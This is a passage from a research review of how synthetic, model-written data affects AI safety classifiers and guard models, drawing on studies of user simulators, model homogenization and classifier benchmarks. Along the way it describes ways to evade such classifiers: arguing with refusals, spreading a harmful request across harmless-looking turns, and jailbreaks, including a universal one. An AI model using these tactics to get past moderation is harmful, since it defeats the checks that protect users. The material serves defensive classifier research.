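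The other approach is to train a model on what people write. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the human turns in about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The best model, UserLM-8b, opened conversations with about as much variety in vocabulary as real users, and much more than GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants make worse simulators, which is plausible because assistant training rewards complete, well-organized text. In customer service, *TRACER* (2026) similarly reports that a small trained simulator revealed information more gradually than prompted Gemini and Doubao models.

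How closely UserLM-8b resembles real users depends on the test. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it came closest to real users on most measures. Its mix of feedback types differed from the human mix by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 45.4 for GPT-4o-mini. But many of the test conversations came from the collection it had trained on, and its messages were short partly because the recommended settings discarded any longer than 25 words. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored 62.0 out of 100 overall, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and it sometimes introduced itself as the service agent. Training on human turns probably helps most when the people were doing something similar to what the developer wants to simulate.

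Only one of these comparisons measures how the simulator used in training affects real users' preferences. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. In writing tasks with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from human turns, they preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. On an automated benchmark, adding personas closed part of the gap, but using a larger role-playing model didn't significantly help. So a simulator's unrealistic habits can affect a system trained with it, although here the system was an assistant trained with reinforcement learning.

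### What this could mean for a safety classifier

Conversations generated with simulated users will probably include few users who are terse, angry or confused, or who explain themselves gradually. The simulated schoolteacher who forgot her password greeted the assistant and stated her whole problem in one message. A real schoolteacher might type "router not working", answer "netgear" when asked for the brand, and lose her temper at the third suggestion. If anger appears only in the harmful conversations used to train a safety classifier, the classifier might flag her conversation as harmful.

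Unfamiliar style may be a smaller problem than gradual disclosure. The base model was trained on a great deal of careless human writing, so the classifier could handle a missing greeting even if every conversation in its own training data included one. Gradual disclosure is harder because it spreads the evidence of harm across several messages. Someone who wants to get into a neighbor's router might ask how resets work, then whether one is possible from outside the house, and only later mention whose router it is. If simulated users put the whole request in their first message, the classifier is trained on few examples where it has to combine harmless-looking turns.

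As with drift, these gaps become shortcuts only if they correlate with the label. Pushback might, because a simulator like Luna may protest more often when the assistant wrongly refuses a harmless request than when it rightly refuses a harmful one. A classifier could then learn to treat arguing with a refusal as a sign that the conversation is harmless, and an attacker could exploit this by arguing.

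That prediction is uncertain, however, because Huang's challenges included factual disagreements as well as refusals, and nobody had told Luna to play an attacker. When a different model judged a smaller set of challenges, people also pushed back about twice as often when the assistant was wrong (27% versus 14%). If that is how people behave, protest would be weak evidence that the assistant was wrong.

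The comparisons also provide little evidence about people who want something harmful. The τ-bench participants were playing customers, and Liu and colleagues used only the non-toxic part of one of their two sources of real conversations. Real attackers may be more patient and articulate than ordinary users. If so, simulated users would resemble attackers more closely than they resemble ordinary users, and a classifier trained on simulated conversations would then be more likely to misclassify harmless messages from ordinary users.

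## Whether different models write alike

A developer could dilute the habits of any one generator by using several, and the *SingGuard-NSFA* pipeline already draws on 74 models. This helps less the more habits the models share. They do seem to share some, though the best-known study probably overstates how many. Most of the evidence is indirect, because it comes from single answers to harmless questions rather than from safety dialogues.

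Homogenization is a loss of variety in text. It can mean that one model keeps giving the same answer, or that different models all give the same answer. If one model repeats itself, generating text with additional models adds variety, unless they give that same answer too.

Variety can also be lexical (in the words) or semantic (in the ideas). "I forgot my router password" and "I can't remember the login for my router" use mostly different words for the same idea. Training a classifier on a hundred paraphrases of that request might stop it from relying on particular words, but the paraphrases would all give the same reason for asking about a router.

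### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended questions from real conversations with ChatGPT, leaving out toxic ones. They asked more than 70 models 100 of these questions, 50 times each. The questions included requests for a metaphor about time, a motto for a self-help page and a description of some iPhone cases. The sampling settings allowed plenty of randomness, so a model could have given 50 different answers to the same question.

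To compare two answers, they converted each into an embedding and took the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Across the 25 models the paper covers in detail, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which averaged 0.81, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

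Questions with more possible answers didn't produce much more variety. Average similarity was 0.80 for questions that at least one annotator thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest. Rewording the question made little difference either. Average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording, and 0.78 between answers to a question and its paraphrase. Developers who paraphrase the generator's prompt to get more varied data may therefore gain little.

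In one example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models and reported that the metaphors formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automatic raters can handle several good answers to one question. For 50 of the questions, 25 people rated each of 750 answers, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs. They then correlated the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four judges and 56 ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, the score was how predictable the answer was under the model. The correlations fell when they kept only answers of similar quality, and also when they kept only answers that people disagreed about. They concluded that these systems are poorly calibrated in such cases.

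Part of that drop is a statistical artifact. Removing the best and worst answers narrows the range of human ratings, which lowers the correlation even if the scorer is as accurate as before. A reward model might easily tell a 2 from a 5 but look almost random on answers that average between 3.4 and 3.6, where the differences between human averages are mostly noise. Disputed answers have a similar problem because their averages tend to fall near the middle of the scale. The disputed subsets for single answers also contained only 2% to 16% of the 750.

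A more direct test would check whether a reward model gives very different scores to two answers that people rate equally. If it does, training a chatbot on those scores would arbitrarily favor one good answer over another and make the chatbot's answers less varied.

### A stricter comparison

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined these results, partly with data that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They had Claude Fable 5 record what each metaphor compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and only 3.3% to weaving. Of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor and 13.6% to a weaver, and some of these answers offered several metaphors.

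The description of two clusters was therefore wrong. It came from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation. But this correction isn't very reassuring, because a set of answers in which 90% use the same metaphor is even less varied than two equal clusters would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues summarize the spread as an effective number of metaphors:

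*N* = exp( −Σ *p* log *p* )

Here *p* is each metaphor's share of the total, so three equally common metaphors give *N* = 3. The 15 models scored 6.2 overall, but that includes 132 answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, *N* was just 1.9. Time was also an unusually favorable example for the hivemind claim, because it drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics tested.

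Their main objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated questions, which typically fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Such answers, like a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen in the air, have little in common. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar, even if two people had written them independently.

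Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs in two ways, by having a model label the ideas and by running a clustering algorithm on the embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
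| Same question, different ideas (labeled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (found by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same question, same model (Jiang and colleagues) | not reported | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. But the pairs in the last row exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

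That surviving part is mostly evidence that models repeat themselves, because each pair in the last row comes from a single model. The evidence that different models converge is weaker. Pairs from different models have an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is about the same as the similarity of pairs with different ideas. The comparison is rough because it sets averages against medians and the two analyses used different numbers of questions.

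For training data, however, the stricter baseline may remove too much. Models wrote both answers in every pair, so the baseline includes any style that models share, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If every model writes in the same tidy, helpful register, a river metaphor and a thief metaphor will look more alike, and researchers using this baseline will attribute the similarity to the question. The baseline may be acceptable for measuring creativity, but a classifier could use the shared register as a shortcut.

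Human answers would help separate the two explanations. People might also compare time to a river, since the metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from people but didn't use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

The same gap affects what they consider the original paper's best-designed measurement. For each question, Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers of 25 models and took the 50 that were most alike, which came from about eight models on average. They would have come from one model if each model had a completely distinct way of answering, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human writers.

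*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) does include a comparison with human writing, though for a different property. It measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so a perplexity of 1 means the model can predict the text completely. For Llama 3.1 8B, median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on answers from other models of similar size and 7.0 on answers from people. By this measure, other models write much more like Llama than people do. The human answers were also about a third as long, which probably raises their perplexity because the opening words of an answer are usually the hardest to predict. The models' writing still differs enough that classifiers can often identify which model wrote a text.

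### Asking for variety

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to make output more varied. Most pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8, and they concluded that developers need to address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out other fixes, especially since they doubt that min-p increases diversity at all.

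They tested five rewordings of the prompt instead. The most effective one began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". It raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the answers' embeddings spread. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, counting only answers that a model could assign to an idea.

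It is less clear that the models produced more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of answers that the labeling model couldn't assign to any idea also roughly doubled, which makes the count hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were still good.

A similar instruction might therefore make a generator's wording more varied without adding new kinds of harmful requests. It could also make the data less realistic, because a schoolteacher locked out of her router is unlikely to describe the problem with startling imagery.

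### What narrow text does to a trained system

Research on detoxification offers some evidence about the effect of narrow training text. A detoxification model rewrites insulting sentences politely, so it trains on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. A language model can write either half of each pair, and which half it writes seems to matter.

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had language models write the toxic half of each training pair. They modified five models from the Llama, Qwen and Cogito families not to refuse, then gave them non-toxic sentences and asked them to add profanity while keeping the meaning. They trained a small rewriting model, BART, on the resulting pairs and tested it on toxic sentences written by people. They gave its rewrites a combined score from 0 to 1 for how non-toxic, faithful and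 fluent they were.

| Toxic training text | Different insults in the training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 390 | 0.481 |
| Written by models, starting from neutral sentences | 293–367 | 0.428–0.459 |
| Written by models, starting from negative film reviews | 326–386 | 0.322–0.362 |

All ten synthetic datasets produced worse results than the human dataset, by up to 0.159. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the synthetic data's narrow vocabulary. For example, Qwen3-32B used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

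Their results don't fit this explanation very well. The datasets based on film reviews contained more distinct insults on average than those based on neutral sentences (360 versus 326), but led to much lower scores. Pletenev and colleagues attribute most of that larger drop to distorted meaning, because adding insults to a negative review often changes what it says.

Vocabulary doesn't clearly explain the remaining, smaller drops of 0.022 to 0.053 either. The best synthetic dataset came from Cogito, which used fewer different insults than three of the other four models. Relying heavily on one word also doesn't correspond to lower scores. The top word made up 42% of the uses of the five most common insults in the human data, 41% in Llama 3 8B's data and 56% in Qwen3-32B's, yet Qwen's data produced better results than Llama's.

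Other differences between human and synthetic insults may matter as much. In the three examples the paper prints side by side, the people wrote entirely in lowercase without punctuation, while the model capitalized its sentences and ended one with an exclamation mark. Simulated users write just as tidily, which could affect a trained system regardless of how many insults its training data contains.

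Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *SynthDetoxM*. They took toxic sentences from existing human-labeled collections and had nine open-source models write neutral versions. A filter kept the best version of each sentence. They then trained the same rewriting model on either 400 of these pairs per language or 400 pairs written by people.

The synthetic pairs did better in all three languages tested. In one set of results, they scored 0.460 against 0.446 in German, 0.402 against 0.344 in Spanish and 0.475 against 0.472 in Russian. The Russian difference is negligible in these results, but another table in the paper shows a larger one. Using all 4,000 synthetic pairs per language raised the scores further.

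This comparison somewhat favors the synthetic data, because the filter selected sentences for being non-toxic and faithful to the original, two of the three qualities the test measures. GPT-4o also preferred the output of the model trained on the full synthetic dataset, by 59% to 19%, but model judges may favor text from models similar to themselves.

Still, the two studies are compatible if the results depend on which half of each training pair the language model wrote. In Pletenev and colleagues' experiment, the rewriting model was trained on synthetic insults and tested on human ones. In *SynthDetoxM*, the insults were human in both training and testing, and only the polite sentences the model learned to imitate were synthetic. Pletenev and colleagues also cite an earlier English experiment in which human toxic text paired with synthetic neutral text worked about as well as fully human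 data. But the two studies used different languages, base models and test sets, and nobody has compared the two arrangements under the same conditions.

A safety classifier resembles Pletenev and colleagues' system when its training data contain synthetic requests but its users are people. Synthetic answers are probably less of a problem, because a classifier that checks a chatbot's answers will also be used on model-written text, as will a reward model. A classifier's task is also easier than a rewriting model's, since it has to recognize that a message is abusive but doesn't have to find a polite replacement for each insult. It may therefore work with a narrower vocabulary in its training data.

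### Mixing several generators

Jiang and colleagues warn that developers who combine several generators may overestimate how much variety they gain. Schaffelder and Gatt measured this gain using Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 questions and instructions with human-written answers. They replaced the human-written answers with answers from a single Llama 3.1 model in one version, and from four different models of similar size in another. They then trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on these versions and on the original.

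The synthetic answers were less varied than the human ones, mainly in their wording. On a scale where 100 means that answers share no word sequences, the human answers scored 89 and the synthetic ones 80. New words also appeared more slowly in the synthetic answers as the amount of text grew. Semantic diversity was almost the same, at 0.97 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Schaffelder and Gatt computed it by comparing random sentences from across the dataset. Most of these sentences answer different questions, so they would differ in meaning whoever wrote them. Like the hivemind's original baseline, this comparison is weak evidence of whether models give the same answer to the same question.

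After training, they measured how predictable each student's output was to the original Llama model. Higher perplexity means less predictable output:

| Training answers | Perplexity of the 8B student's output |
|---|---|
| One generator | 1.26 |
| Four generators | 1.38 |
| People | 2.68 |

Using four generators closed about 8% of the gap between one generator and people. For the 70B student, it closed between 9% and 20%, depending on the size of the generators. Students trained on text from several generators predicted human-written answers better than students trained on text from one.

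Variety may not account for all of these modest gains. The single generator was always a Llama model, and so was the student. Adding Qwen or Gemma makes the training text less like Llama's, which raises perplexity even if every generator is repetitive. To separate the two effects, a developer could train Llama on answers from Qwen alone and compare the result with training on a mixture.

Mixing generators also reduced safety in some cases. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the students harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Llama 3.1 70B rated how harmful and how good each response was, and responses that scored at least 4 out of 5 on both counted as dangerous. Among the 8B models, 39% of responses were dangerous. The version trained on one small generator produced 36% of these, compared with 25% if the four versions, including the untrained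 original, had produced equal shares.

For the 70B student, moving from a small to a medium-sized generator reduced the share of dangerous responses when there was only one generator, but larger generators increased it when there were several. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may each have consistent but different limits, so combining their answers gives the student conflicting signals. They didn't test this explanation or have people check the ratings. They also can't separate the effect of having several sources from the effect of mixing different styles.

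The students were chatbots, so these results don't directly show what would happen to a safety classifier. The closest equivalent for a classifier would be inconsistent labels. If each generator labeled its own dialogues, nearly identical requests could receive opposite labels. For example, one generator might treat getting into a hospitalized sister's router as a kindness and another might treat it as a break-in. Using one model to label every dialogue would avoid most of this problem, but that model's biases would then affect the whole dataset.

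Similarity between models also limits what a developer can learn from testing on a new generator. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on text from four generators and tests it on a fifth. A drop in accuracy may mean that the classifier relied on habits of the first four, but steady accuracy may only mean that the fifth has the same habits. If all five models shared the habit behind the "please" shortcut, the test would miss it, so the developer would still need to test the classifier on messages from people.

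## Safety classifiers generated from a written policy

Several developers have built safety classifiers largely from text that models wrote to fit a written policy, and some have tested the classifiers on people. These classifiers often work, and Anthropic's latest one refuses very little ordinary traffic. But in at least two projects, a detector learned a wrong rule from a quirk in the generated data, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of the style of synthetic text on a finished classifier.

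### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The "constitution" in Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system is a plain-language policy that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.

A helpful-only model first writes queries that cover the categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Augmentation then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and varying the chatbot's standing instructions while keeping the meaning. A model also writes disguised versions of the forbidden queries. Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier on users' inputs and another on the chatbot's outputs.

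To limit false alarms, they also added pools of harmless text from outside contractors instead of Claude's users. If the contractors wrote the text themselves, the harmless examples came from both people and models, while the harmful ones came only from models. A classifier could then learn the shortcut of treating human-sounding messages as safe. It would raise few false alarms on real traffic but miss harmful requests that people write in their own words. The model-generated harmless examples weaken this shortcut because they share a style with the harmful ones.

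The best evidence against a severe version of the problem comes from people who tried to break the system. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants to get ten dangerous questions past a prototype. Over an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so they built a more practical version and tested it on automatically generated attempts to get dangerous answers. The new version refused over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

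The practical version's figure for false alarms comes from real users and its figure for protection from synthetic text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2026 summary, adds that participants in a bug bounty program found one universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a domain.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless without the request. This worked better but took about 50% more compute. They reduced the compute by screening every conversation with a very lightweight first stage and sending only suspicious ones to a second.

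The first stage is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the chatbot already computes while it reads and writes. If *a* is the list of those numbers at one token, the probe's estimate of the chance of harm is

*p* = σ( *w* · *a* + *b* )

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over several neighboring tokens before applying σ. Otherwise a single word with a misleadingly high score could flag a whole conversation. The second stage combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier.

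Anthropic reports that the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system adds about 1% to computing costs. The 40-fold saving in the paper's abstract is relative to the single classifier, which costs more to run than the 2025 system, so the saving relative to the 2025 system is smaller.

The gain in protection is less certain than the drop in refusals. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for a system of the 2025 type. At the older system's rate, they would expect about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

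The training data is still synthetic, but real conversations now help set the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks. In earlier tests for the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. This limits false alarms whatever the classifier has learned, but it doesn't measure how much harm the classifier misses. A classifier that relied entirely on the word "please" could be set to meet the same 0.1% target, and it would then catch about 0.1% of the harm.

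### Making generated prompts less clean

Anthropic's papers mention paraphrasing but don't discuss synthetic style as a problem. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from the company Astroware AI and an Indian institute, does, and argues that a classifier trained on prompts that look too clean learns artifacts of generation instead of the safety policy. The developers' own classifier reads only users' prompts. They generated most of its 1.26 million examples from a policy with 2,940 subcategories and took several steps to make the prompts more realistic.

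The first is style anchoring. The pipeline retrieves an existing prompt on a related topic, and the generator copies its length, tone and kind of vocabulary when writing a harmful prompt and a harmless twin in a single call. If the retrieved prompt is a misspelled fragment in lowercase, both new prompts should be too, so bad spelling won't predict the label.

This depends on where the anchors come from, and many of them may not be real messages. The developers list 161,345 anchors and difficult harmless examples. ToxicChat and WildChat, the two sources that most clearly consist of ordinary users' messages, supply 10,685 of these, about 7%. Another 20,963 are listed under XSTest, a benchmark with only 450 prompts, so most must be copies or variants. If a model wrote the variants, the generator is partly copying another model's style.

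The second step corrects the length of the prompts. The developers sort prompts into length bands, and they found that the generator tends to write about one band longer than requested. They therefore request more short prompts than they need and keep very short fragments from being expanded. Another rewriting step then makes some prompts sound more human. Simulated users also tend to be wordier and more polite than people, so these corrections address a real difference.

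The third step is the matched pairing described earlier. An invented pair that also matches in tone might be:

- "how do students copy essays without the teacher noticing, got one due friday"
- "how do students copy essays without the teacher noticing, got 30 to mark by friday"

The first person wants to cheat and the second wants to catch cheating, and only the last few words tell them apart.

The developers' own recipe is more rigid. Each harmless twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or statistics, and its specification names four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or similar references. A twin written this way might ask what university regulations say about copied essays. If many twins sound like this, pairing could replace one shortcut with another, because the classifier could learn that a scholarly tone means "harmless". It might then flag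 the teacher with 30 essays to mark, who cites no regulations.

The developers tested two sizes of the guard on seven public benchmarks. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags).

| | 0.8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 90.9 | 92.1 |
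| Harmless prompts flagged | 4.3% | 4.7% or 3.5% |
| Harmful prompts missed | 9.5% | 7.7% or 9.6% |

The report gives two different pairs of error rates for the larger model. The best competing open guard averaged 87.0.

These scores don't show whether anchoring, length correction or pairing helped. Testing that would require an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and retrains the model, and the main results include none for these three steps. The guard may also have had an advantage on some tests, because the anchors include the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks. The larger model's biggest leads over its best competitor, 8.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.3 on WildGuard, are on two of those four. But it also leads by 6.4 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which was not used as a source of anchors.

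The developers argue that the guard is better than these scores suggest. They reviewed 1,420 of its failures, judged that 77% of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks, and revised the smaller model's F1 up to 95.3. But they didn't look for cases where the guard had agreed with a wrong label, so the review could only improve its score.

### When foreign script became a sign of harm

An early version of the same guard is the clearest example of a classifier learning an artifact. Its developers had translated only the harmful prompts, so non-Latin script predicted harm in the training data. The classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near-total confidence, an error that an English test set would not have exposed.

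They responded by translating both members of each pair into 46 languages and asking the translating models to preserve slang and tone. This only partly worked. On a multilingual test, the smaller model flagged these shares of safe prompts:

| Language group | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 45.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 25.4% |
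| Arabic script | 22.9% | 27.7% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 26.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 28.7% |

Non-Latin script can't be the whole explanation anymore, because the guard does about as well on Chinese and Arabic as on English. The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in the two worst groups, partly because the translating models refused to translate some. But in their own figures, three groups with much better results have an even smaller share of harmful examples. A shortage would also be more likely to make the guard miss harm than raise false alarms. The translations may be worse in some languages, or the base model may know those languages less well, but the report includes no test of either possibility.

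### Checking labels through debate

Realistic wording doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Labels are hardest to get right near the boundary between what the policy allows and what it forbids, where these developers want most of their examples. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a debate between models to check the labels.

The pipeline starts with a description of the task and a few unlabeled examples. A model lists dimensions along which cases can vary, and possible values for each. The pipeline picks a value and a target label at random, and the generator writes a borderline example with a reason for the label. An "advocate" then defends that label and never changes its position, while two judges decide independently and can revise their decisions in a second round. If both judges agree with the target label, the example enters the training set. Otherwise the generator rewrites it using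 the judges' objections, and the pipeline discards it if repeated attempts fail.

In one case, the target label was "no health advice" and the example explained what an adjuvant in a flu vaccine does. One judge at first called this health advice, then accepted the argument that the example recommended nothing to the reader.

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks and trained small models on them. The tasks were to check how an agent handles repeated messages, whether it reveals employees' locations, whether a research plan follows instructions, and whether a text contains health advice. These tasks are narrower than general safety classification. The "human" tests are also partly model-written, since a language model wrote the research plans and a person introduced the errors.

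GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy improved on every test:

| Task | Human-curated test, before → after | Synthetic test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 52% → 96% | 60% → 93% |
| Employee locations | 70% → 87% | 85% → 98% |
| Research plans | 52% → 93% | 53% → 98% |
| Health advice | 80% → 89% | 91% → 99% |

After training, the model scored on average about 6 points higher on the synthetic tests than on the human-curated ones. The untrained model already had a gap of about 9 points, so the gap after training doesn't show that the model learned a shortcut. Synthetic tests can simply be easier. GPT-5-mini, which generated the data, scored 94% on the synthetic health test and only 73% on the human-curated one.

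In Mazza and Levi's ablation, accuracy on human-curated data was 85% with debate, 58% without any check, and 53% when a single model criticized and revised its own examples. Checking the labels clearly mattered, but the ablation doesn't show that the debate did. The version without checks also lacked the rewriting step, and nobody tested two independent judges without an advocate.

GPT-5-mini also played every role. Its judges can catch an example that doesn't match its label, and more than 30% of the debates on research plans involved some disagreement or a rejected label. The judges are less likely to catch a misreading of the policy that all instances of GPT-5-mini share. They would then agree on the wrong label, and the student would learn it.

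### Removing the synthetic data

Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe a different kind of ablation in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They built Roblox Guard 1.0 for the gaming platform Roblox, whose policy covers 25 categories, including some that few public datasets contain, such as directing users off the platform. One model generated adversarial prompts from the policy, three others generated responses, and two more served as judges. This process produced 173,831 of the guard's 384,233 training examples, and the rest came from public safety datasets.

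When Nandwana and colleagues retrained the guard without the synthetic examples, its F1 fell sharply on Roblox's own test and less on most others:

| Test | With synthetic data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own test | 79.6 | 20.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation benchmark | 70.3 | 49.2 |
| WildGuard responses | 80.6 | 68.3 |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| BeaverTails responses | 87.3 | 85.3 |

People wrote the adversarial prompts in Roblox's test, and policy experts labeled the responses, so training on synthetic data helped the guard handle human requests. However, removing the synthetic data also removed Roblox's policy categories and nearly half the training examples. A guard that has never trained on a rule against moving users to another platform will miss violations of it, whoever writes them. To measure how much synthetic text hurts the guard, Nandwana and colleagues would have to replace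 the synthetic examples with the same number of human-written examples of the same rules.

Their data also contains a possible shortcut that they don't discuss. The judges labeled 74% of Mistral's responses and 77% of Qwen's as violations, but only 45% of Llama's. The Qwen model had been modified to refuse less, and differences in how often the three models refuse may explain part of the gap. A classifier trained on this data could learn to rate a response as less harmful because it is written in Llama's style. Using three generators adds variety, but it prevents this shortcut only if a similar share of each generator's responses are violations. A developer could fix the imbalance by sampling the same number of violations and non-violations from each.

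### From generated conversations to human ones

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* makes the most direct comparison of synthetic and human conversations. The synthetic test uses eight-turn conversations built from templates that GPT-4o-mini paraphrased. The human test combines 750 attack conversations, which the paper describes as human-authored, with 222 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. These all have three user turns.

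Llama Guard 3's AUROC dropped to 0.695 on the human test, while Qwen3Guard still performed well. Of the paper's own detectors, which were trained only on synthetic conversations, the two main ones ranked the human conversations well, with AUROCs of 0.919 and 0.929. A simpler model scored 0.491, about chance, and a weighted sum of warning signals scored 0.063, meaning it nearly always ranked harmless chats above attacks. One of those signals was how far a conversation moves from its opening topic, and real people change the subject for harmless reasons.

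Even the better detectors, which ranked chats well, did not have reliable thresholds. The detector with an AUROC of 0.919 caught only 20.7% of human attacks at a threshold meant to catch 90% of synthetic ones, and it flagged 1.8% of harmless chats. A developer who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the detector had transferred, even though it missed most human attacks at the synthetic threshold.

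The synthetic conversations also contained an artifact. In one group, the harmless versions discussed famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the harmful versions used invented names. The name-recognition software found more names in the harmless versions, which reversed one of the warning signals. In the first version of the dataset, the main detector scored 1.000 on this group when its training data included similar conversations, and 0.000 when the group was left out of training. It may have learned that recognizable names mean "harmless", a rule that would be useless elsewhere.

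Llama Guard 3 wasn't trained on these conversations, so it can't have learned that rule from them, and its drop in performance doesn't show that synthetic training data damaged it. Qwen3Guard's performance did not drop similarly, although its training data was partly synthetic, according to the comparison in *HaloGuard 1.0*. The same comparison says the original Llama Guard was trained on collected and annotated examples.

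Several other differences could explain the drop. The human conversations are shorter and involve other kinds of attack. Their labelers may have applied a different standard from Llama Guard's policy. The synthetic test may also be easy, as Mazza and Levi's tests were for models that had never trained on their data. Each synthetic attack was paired with a harmless example on the same topic, while the human attacks and harmless chats come from separate collections. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing which collection a conversation came from, and this might have inflated the 0.919 as well.

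The paper reports an AUROC of 0.997 for Qwen3Guard, but also states that it would have to flag every harmless human chat to catch 90% of the attacks. These figures cannot both be right, so the exact scores for the two existing guards deserve some caution.

Before the human comparison, the paper ran its closest equivalent to a controlled test of wording. Its first synthetic dataset reused a small set of templates, with one user message appearing 200 times. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates while the topics, labels and number of turns stayed the same. When the main detector was retrained and tested on the paraphrased data, its AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, which the paper attributes to memorized templates. But a variant without a penalty for using conversation length improved from 0.881 to 0.931, so some of the change may come from how each detector happened to train. Both datasets were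 synthetic, so the comparison can't measure the effect of replacing a model's wording with a person's.

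## What safety-trained generators leave out of the data

Developers of safety classifiers need examples of harmful text, but companies train most language models to refuse to write it. Helpful-only models, which lack this training, avoid the problem, but many developers use safety-trained models, and when these refuse, the examples are missing from the dataset. If the developer gets the examples from a less restricted model instead, that model may write most of the harmful text and the safety-trained model most of the harmless text, and a classifier could learn to tell the two models apart. Published datasets show both gaps and lopsided labels, but it is less certain how much these problems have damaged the classifiers trained on that data.

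### Risks that the models refused to write

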